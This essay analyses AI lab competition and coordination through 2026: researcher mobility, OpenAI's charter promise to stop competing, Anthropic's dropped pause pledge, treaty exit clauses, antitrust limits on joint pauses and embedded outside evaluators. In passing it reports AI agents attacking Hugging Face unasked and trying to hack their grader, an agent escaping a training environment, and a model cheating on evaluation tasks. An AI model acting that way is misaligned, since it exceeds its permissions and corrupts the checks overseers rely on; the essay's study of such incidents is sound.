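Knowing a rival well can also deepen distrust. Amodei spent more than four years at OpenAI, and in early 2026 he called the company "mendacious" in a message to colleagues and said he had often seen such behaviour from Altman. A theory that attributes conflict to misunderstanding explains little when the parties think they understand each other. Amodei may be wrong about Altman, but more contact is unlikely to change his mind.

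Some people take documents as well as what they remember. In 2016 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left with thousands of confidential files and founded a start-up that Uber soon bought. Uber settled the resulting lawsuit with shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. Apple is now suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal code names to get confidential information from job candidates.

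Companies react by sharing less. Nolan writes that DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers to stop competitors from benefiting. The embargo probably made DeepMind less attractive to researchers who wanted to publish, so a measure against leaks may have encouraged some of them to leave.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) believes that competition for staff can make companies more careful, and calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

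This could work even though pressure from customers has not. Airline passengers can't judge an airline's maintenance, but AI researchers know what careful work looks like, and companies badly need them. However, Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim, and he refers only to "practice X" without naming a company that copied it.

Published safety frameworks are the best test of the claim. In September 2023 Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models reached specified levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies committed to testing for dangerous capabilities and set out in advance how they would respond. DeepMind acknowledged that the wider discussion of such policies had informed its own, so the idea very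 probably spread from one company to another. The idea also came partly from outside Anthropic, which had worked with the group that became METR. That group's founder, Beth Barnes, had also left OpenAI.

It is much less clear that job candidates caused the copying. The British government pressed companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta and xAI published theirs only as the deadline arrived in February 2025. Government pressure can explain that part of the spread on its own.

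Competition can also weaken a practice after it has spread. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic's original policy pledged not to train more capable models until the company could guarantee adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic removed this pledge in February 2026. According to The State of AI, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic that year because of its reputation for safety, then quit. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving forward.

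A race to the top probably works best for practices that cost little. The company in the earlier example lost $2 billion by delaying a model for two months of tests. If its caution attracted researchers worth an extra $20 million each, it would need 100 of them to break even. If it published a safety policy instead, it might need only one. Anthropic's choices fit this pattern. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

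Competition for researchers also gives AI companies a reason to move fast. Axios reports that top researchers care about computing power and influence as well as money, and staff told Nolan that frustration over Google's position in the race was one reason people had left DeepMind. A company that slowed down alone might lose researchers to one that didn't. Amodei says a company can best lead by example when it is ahead, but admits that getting ahead also speeds up everyone else.

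### Non-competes, secrecy and pay

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, makes it unusually easy to leave for a rival. Since 1872 the state has refused, with narrow exceptions, to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. Its courts also won't block a move just because the employee is bound to use what they learned in the old job. The employer has to show that the employee has taken trade secrets or threatens to.

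The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that workers in the Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than average. Computer workers elsewhere in California also moved often, but workers in the state's other industries did not, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Michigan provides a cleaner test because it began allowing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that the rate at which inventors there changed jobs then fell about 8% relative to states that still refused to enforce the clauses. The drop was larger among specialists, whom frontier researchers presumably resemble.

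Under stricter rules, Anthropic's founders might have had to wait a year or more before competing with OpenAI. British courts enforce reasonable non-competes, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had kept some of its British staff from joining rivals for up to 12 months while continuing to pay them. After a year, much of what a researcher knows about a company's plans is out of date.

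American companies rely more on pay and secrecy. Google and Meta have offered researchers large grants of shares that they can sometimes turn into cash within months. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped this condition after the news site Vox revealed it. Such agreements can stop researchers from warning the public, but they do little to stop a new employer from using their skills.

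Allowing non-competes in California would probably mean fewer new competitors and fewer leaks. It would also make it harder for people to leave an employer they thought reckless, and a race to the top can't work unless researchers are free to choose the more careful company.

### Scientists in the Cold War

Scientists from rival states also talked to each other during the Cold War. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet, American and other scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defences. In 1986, a private American group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to show that outsiders could verify a ban on nuclear tests. These scientists exchanged arguments and measurements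 but went back to work in their own countries, whereas AI researchers share much more because they join rival companies or found them.

Joseph Rotblat, one of the organisers of Pugwash, was a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project at the end of 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb. He could not have started a more responsible bomb project of his own, because governments controlled the uranium and the factories, and American security officials suspected him of spying. He turned to medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons. Amodei, by contrast, could raise money, rent computing power and hire his colleagues within months, and his old employer publicly wished him well.

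Government scientists cannot quit and found a rival state the way AI researchers found rival companies. A new state needs territory and people, which existing states usually fight to keep. Someone who wants to use weapons knowledge elsewhere has to take it to a government, as A. Q. Khan did in the 1970s when he took centrifuge designs from his job at a Dutch company to Pakistan. Eighty years after the first atomic bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

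The security dilemma is a theory of why existing states arm. Among AI companies, distrust can also lead people to found a new competitor. This makes restraint harder to organise, even though people at rival companies can campaign for it together, as more than 1,100 did in July 2026. If the existing companies agreed to slow down, some of their staff could leave and found a start-up to go faster. The agreement wouldn't bind that start-up, which would still need chips and money.

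## OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and other conditional commitments

Distrust has added competitors to the AI race, but OpenAI has promised to stop competing if a careful rival is about to build AGI first, and to help that rival instead. It made this promise in its 2018 charter, when it was a non-profit with little to sell. If other companies believed the promise, the leader could take its time at the end of the race, when haste would probably be most dangerous.

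### The conditions

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said it feared late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

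OpenAI did not say who would judge a rival's values. Presumably it would do so itself, and it would lose much of its business if it decided in the rival's favour. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for such a rival, but its founders distrust OpenAI's leaders, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes a bitter battle between the two companies. The two also disagree about what good values require. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its models. OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*), and each company could call its decision responsible.

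OpenAI would also have to estimate the odds without seeing its rival's unreleased models. Suppose it gave Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 65%. Anthropic would meet the charter's example trigger, but OpenAI could answer that it expected to get there first and so had no reason to stop competing. If Google also had a 55% chance, OpenAI would find nothing in the charter about which of the two to help. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely.

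Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who monitor OpenAI's legal structure. Anyone who believes that would probably give OpenAI's closest rivals better-than-even odds of building one too within two years. But OpenAI will never have to keep its promise to stop competing if it always thinks it is ahead.

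"Assisting" could mean sharing safety research, lending engineers or handing over chips. Extra chips might make the rival go faster, so they would help only if the rival used them for safety work. "Stop competing" is just as unclear. OpenAI could stop training larger models but keep selling ChatGPT, or it could close the business that pays for its computing.

Even if everyone believed the promise, it might have mixed effects. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with nobody close behind has less reason to cut safety. But the promise also makes getting ahead more valuable, because the company that did so would receive OpenAI's help. OpenAI also gave itself a reason to race in the same charter, writing that it had to be "on the cutting edge" because advocacy alone would not be enough.

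### What remains of the promise

In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* but left out its promise to stop competing. The closest passage is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the omission does not support so strong a conclusion, because OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter. The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September.

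OpenAI has said little publicly about how it now regards the clause. Altman promised in April to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not say whether the new ones replaced the old. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave the clause a little more legal weight. OpenAI wanted to turn its business, which a non-profit had controlled until then, into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". A San Francisco court would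 hear any dispute, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

This still doesn't make the clause binding on the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that OpenAI would have had to put it in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding legal document. California could probably go to court if OpenAI took the charter down. It would have much more trouble suing OpenAI for failing to step aside, since every condition depends on OpenAI's own judgment. A rival that hoped for help has no contract with OpenAI to sue under, and ordinary people, whom the promise is meant to protect, probably couldn't sue either. Delaware's attorney general represents the non-profit's beneficiaries, whom WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* describes as "all of humanity".

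Another part of the agreement, which may matter more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. If leaving the race counted as such an issue, shareholders would find it harder to challenge the decision. But OpenAI hasn't explained publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security". The people making the decision would also have divided loyalties, because all but two of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website.

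The restructuring also removed some of what had made the promise believable. The non-profit lost direct control of the business, and the limits on investors' returns disappeared, so investors now have far more to lose if OpenAI stops competing. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* had described both the clause and those limits as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

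### The commitment problem

OpenAI had little to lose when it promised in 2018 to stop competing, because it had no shareholders to disappoint and no large business to give up. Keeping the promise now could cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a commitment problem, because the promise falls due when OpenAI is most tempted to break it. A rival that understands this cannot relax, even if it thinks OpenAI's leaders were sincere when they made the promise. Some of those leaders, including Amodei and Sutskever, have since left.

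A promise is easier to believe if the company has to commit resources before anyone tests the promise. OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing power they need, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A company that didn't care about safety would be less willing to use that extra computing power, so using it now gives outsiders better evidence that the company cares than a plan to use it later would.

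Other people also need to be able to tell whether the company keeps its word. Product releases are public, but few outsiders know when a company starts training a model. An independent inspector can check what the public can't see, as long as the company can't switch to a more lenient one when it dislikes the result.

The penalty for breaking a promise also has to be large enough. In the earlier example, a company lost $2 billion by delaying a model for two months. If it had promised that delay and had an even chance of getting away with breaking the promise, only a penalty of more than $4 billion would make the promise worth keeping. Under SB 53, a California law that requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Damage to the company's reputation might cost it far more, but only if customers, staff or investors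 cared enough to leave.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its safety requirements in response to a rival. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets out how the company decides when a model is safe enough to develop and release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

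OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published the framework.

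A careless rival makes the condition about overall risk easier to satisfy. If criminals can already get dangerous help from the rival's model, a second model that gives similar help may add little to the danger. OpenAI could therefore loosen its safeguards and honestly conclude that the overall risk had hardly changed.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a firmer limit. Suppose three companies block 99%, 95% and 80% of requests for help with weapons, and the first two have adopted OpenAI's rule. Both could loosen their safeguards until they blocked just over 80%, but neither could go further unless the third did so first. The result would be a race to the bottom, with the least careful company setting the minimum for the other two.

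Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. From October 2024, an exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause altogether.

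Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Kaplan, an Anthropic executive, was blunter about the competition, telling *Time* that the company didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, includes the argument that if one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

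The strength of this argument depends on how rivals would respond. In Gan's model, slowing down alone could reduce the risk, but rivals sped up if the prize was small. Anthropic's argument is strongest when applied to a long pause, after which it might no longer have a leading model to study. A short pause might only reduce its lead.

Competition was also foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, since OpenAI and Google were already racing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

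Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one member of Anthropic's board defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Unlike Ulysses, whose crew had orders to ignore him when he heard the Sirens, Anthropic could free itself by publishing a new version of its policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from the plans for its own safety work. The policy also provides for risk reports and outside reviews of them. Such reports make reviews like METR's in November possible. A promise to disclose risks is weaker than a promise to pause, but Anthropic can keep it whatever its rivals do, and outsiders can more easily check whether it has.

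### How treaties let states leave

States also include exit clauses in their treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June.

The naval treaties of the 1930s are a closer match for OpenAI's clause about careless rivals. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limits on their warships that France and Italy did not accept. Any of the three could exceed its limits if it thought an outsider's new ships threatened its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would build and why, and they could then build more in proportion.

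A second London treaty, signed in 1936 without Japan, had a similar clause. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States used it to raise their limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not disclose what it was building. Japan was building two ships of more than 60,000 tons each. The clause let the members respond to a real danger, but it also made their limits depend on what a country outside the treaty did.

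| Promise | What lets its maker out | What it has to do first |
|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | An outsider's new ships threaten its security | Tell the other members how much it will build and why |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests | Give six months' notice with reasons |
| OpenAI's promise to step aside, 2018 | It decides that the rival is not careful or close enough | Nothing |
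| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023–26 | It changes its policy | Publish the new version |
| OpenAI's safeguards, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the change in risk and acknowledge the adjustment |

States and companies both decide for themselves whether they may leave these commitments. The missile treaty was more useful than the companies' promises partly because it required six months' notice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can fail because a firm races secretly before its rival can react. A party that announces its departure six months ahead gives up that advantage. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge looser safeguards, but it has not promised to do so in advance. Companies might accept only a few weeks' notice, because followers in AI have sometimes caught up in less than six months.

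A party that breaks a treaty also risks losing the other side's restraint. If the United States built forbidden defences, the Soviet Union could build them too. OpenAI and Anthropic made their promises to the public and asked their rivals for nothing in exchange, so when Anthropic dropped its pledge, no competitor had a matching obligation to be released from.

### Why companies seldom bind themselves

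Companies could make much firmer promises than states can. Two AI companies could sign a contract to pause at a certain level of capability, each deposit $5 billion with a bank, and let an outside evaluator decide whether either must forfeit its deposit. If cheating had an even chance of being detected, the expected loss of $2.5 billion would outweigh the $2 billion gain in the earlier example. A court could enforce the contract, whereas no court could have kept the United States in the missile treaty. A company can also give a veto to people who don't profit from its sales.

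OpenAI has made some use of this last option. The non-profit's safety committee can halt a model's release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know when or why it made those requests. It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July.

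A contract between rivals might be illegal. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint rests almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. OpenAI's charter clause could raise the same problem, because OpenAI planned to work out its details in agreements with a competitor.

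But antitrust law does not explain why companies rarely bind themselves individually. In 2025, OpenAI could have put its promise in the new company's certificate of incorporation without an agreement with any rival. Anthropic could have required the consent of someone outside the company for changes to its pledge to pause.

Companies may also promise less when a promise carries legal penalties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Breaking it can lead to penalties under SB 53. Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. It lacks the commitment to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of danger, and it says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' involvement. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two documents together describe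 OpenAI's practices and that the company will keep using the older one where it goes beyond the law. That may be true, but OpenAI has kept more freedom to change the stronger promises.

Companies can reasonably argue for keeping some freedom to change their promises. Altman writes that OpenAI once hesitated to release GPT-2 because of worries that now look misplaced, and a binding promise based on those worries might have prevented useful work. A promise could also turn out to require the wrong safeguard. These are better reasons for letting an independent body approve changes than for leaving them to the company that would profit.

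The law professor Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares AI companies with different organisational structures and concludes that they all resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee obtained suggest this is too sweeping, but the history of the stop-competing clause mostly supports it. OpenAI did not mention the clause in its original restructuring plan. It accepted an enforceable duty to publish the charter only when it needed two attorneys general not to oppose a change that would help it raise money.

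## The attempts of 2026 to slow down together

By June 2026, Anthropic had written in an essay on recursive self-improvement that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) welcomed this offer in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* but warned that Anthropic's own lawyers might have good reason to advise against such a deal.

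The law was only one obstacle. The companies distrusted one another, and none could verify what its rivals were doing internally. Whoever slowed down first would fall behind, and nobody could punish a company that broke its word. Between July and November, the companies and their staff worked on these obstacles, mostly one at a time.

### A petition, an accident and a plan

On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them have signed. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

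Several of the signers run the research they would like to slow. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief science officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In a stag hunt, each hunter must want the stag, know that the others want it, and know that they know he does. The statement therefore addressed mistrust, but the signers gave up almost nothing by signing it.

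That same month, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models give them plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

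1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. This would reduce the cost of moving first, because no company would have to slow down alone.
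3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. That step addresses verification and is much cheaper than slowing down.

Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. This was the closest the companies came to the series of small bargains Jervis recommended to states. According to Axios, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed Amodei's call, so the leaders of four of the five American frontier companies now publicly favoured slowing down. Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI had to set its pace according to safety rather than business pressure.

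This agreement is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A leader who planned to cheat would therefore have as much reason to praise a joint slowdown as one who planned to take part.

### A pause and two declarations

OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on 20 September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, and started again on 1 October. It later said that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In the comments on the July statement, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, had written that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI's pause shows that a company will stop alone for a short time after a frightening accident. But OpenAI stopped to deal with its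 own failure, not as part of an agreement with its rivals, so they had no reason to stop as well.

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

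- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use
- a team inside the company that checks whether those controls work
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The outside auditor addresses verification, and the board committee adds some enforcement inside each company. But the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. None of the four layers limits speed, so a company could have all of them and still race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start",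 while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to alert one another to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could reduce mistrust a little. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so a company that slowed down would have had no assurance that several of its main competitors would do the same.

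### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often got access to a model only once it was finished, shortly before its release. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, using the model remotely and relying on OpenAI's written answers for much of the other information it needed. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, so its score depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

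Better tests of finished models would not solve the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who work inside an AI company can examine training, the company's own use of its models and the monitoring systems meant to catch bad behaviour.

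On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

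Apollo's terms are better than those METR accepted in June. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the cuts affect what they can conclude. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. A rival reading the report would therefore at least know where information was missing.

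Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed all this but found that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked like ordinary contract work. The programme will be a good first exchange between rivals if it grows into what Altman promised. Otherwise, Anthropic will have learned that OpenAI is more willing to match a promise than to carry it out.

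Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei reported at the end of November. METR has now worked inside both companies, so it could compare them without passing either one's secrets to the other.

The four assessments at OpenAI cover how models behave and how well the company monitors them. They may show that training is unsafe, but they are not designed to measure its speed. To enforce a slowdown, someone would also have to check when a company starts a large training run, how many chips it uses and how capable its unreleased models are. METR's study of Anthropic in October came closer to such a check because it estimated how fast the company was improving its models.

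### Three announcements in November

On 22 November OpenAI published the measurements of pretraining loss that METR then analysed, and so accepted some of the disadvantage of moving first. The figures also help with verification, but only a little, because they depend on private code that other companies don't have. To compare companies, a neutral party would have to keep a body of text that none of them had trained on and test all their models on it, including unreleased ones.

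On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score closely related to pretraining loss. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

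The proposal is meant to deal with the disadvantage of slowing down first. OpenAI had to decide on its September pause without knowing whether its rivals met the same standard, and will face the same problem the next time it considers stopping. Common rules would prevent careful companies from falling behind. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

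In a second essay published the same day, Amodei proposed new laws and disclosed that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that it had not had an accident. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to help improve later ones.

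Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining was the largest sacrifice that any company made voluntarily. Amodei pointed out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half of its lead. But outsiders can't easily tell how much it gave up. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved its chips to the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's schedules and computing records could settle the matter, and a rival would want to know the answer before deciding whether to reciprocate.

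### How much the companies slowed down

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for less than two weeks, and Anthropic postponed one stage of training for one model. Neither stopped selling AI or developing products. At its annual developer conference on 29 September, during its pause, OpenAI introduced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent.

Companies also kept releasing models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model, on 12 October. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis published scores for new versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6. Amodei says Anthropic has paused some launches, so it might have released more without its new caution, but outsiders can't see the schedule it would otherwise have followed.

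The delays are also small compared with the recent acceleration. METR's staff estimated that Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before. If they are right, then even if the six-week delay had stopped all progress at the company, which it surely did not, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. There is no sign so far that the efforts changed the pace of the industry, but it is too early to say that they failed, because a slowdown that began in November would not yet appear in most measurements.

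### Why rivals may not agree to build less

AI companies might need permission to slow down together, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union needed nobody's permission to limit their missiles. Competition law treats an agreement between rivals to produce less as one of the most serious violations, because a cartel that cuts output can raise the prices customers pay.

The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that a joint pause would be, in form, an agreement not to develop and release products, so a court might condemn it the same way.

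Even a court willing to weigh the benefits might not count safety as one. An association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition was good for the public. A judge might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies, but few lawyers would advise a company to rely on that distinction. A company that lost could have to pay three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

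The agreements that would make a pause work carry the most legal risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and notifies its rivals. The rivals then stop work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but a rival can ignore the warning. A contract with inspections and penalties would let the companies trust one another more, but it would also give a prosecutor the written evidence needed for a case.

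The table sets out roughly where American law stands.

| What the companies do | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone to pause | Usually legal, because they have agreed nothing |
| They lobby together for a new law | Usually legal, because competitors may petition the government jointly |
| They share safety research | Courts normally weigh the benefits against the harm |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Disputed |
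| They agree to limit training or releases | May be illegal whatever the reason |
| They make an agreement that the government has approved under the Defense Production Act | They have a defence if someone sues |
| Congress orders all of them to stop at a certain level of capability | Legal, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The government can permit some agreements between competitors without a new law. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor them when there is a direct threat to national defence, and the government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A separate law gives some protection to joint research, but generally not to agreements that stop the partners from doing other research.

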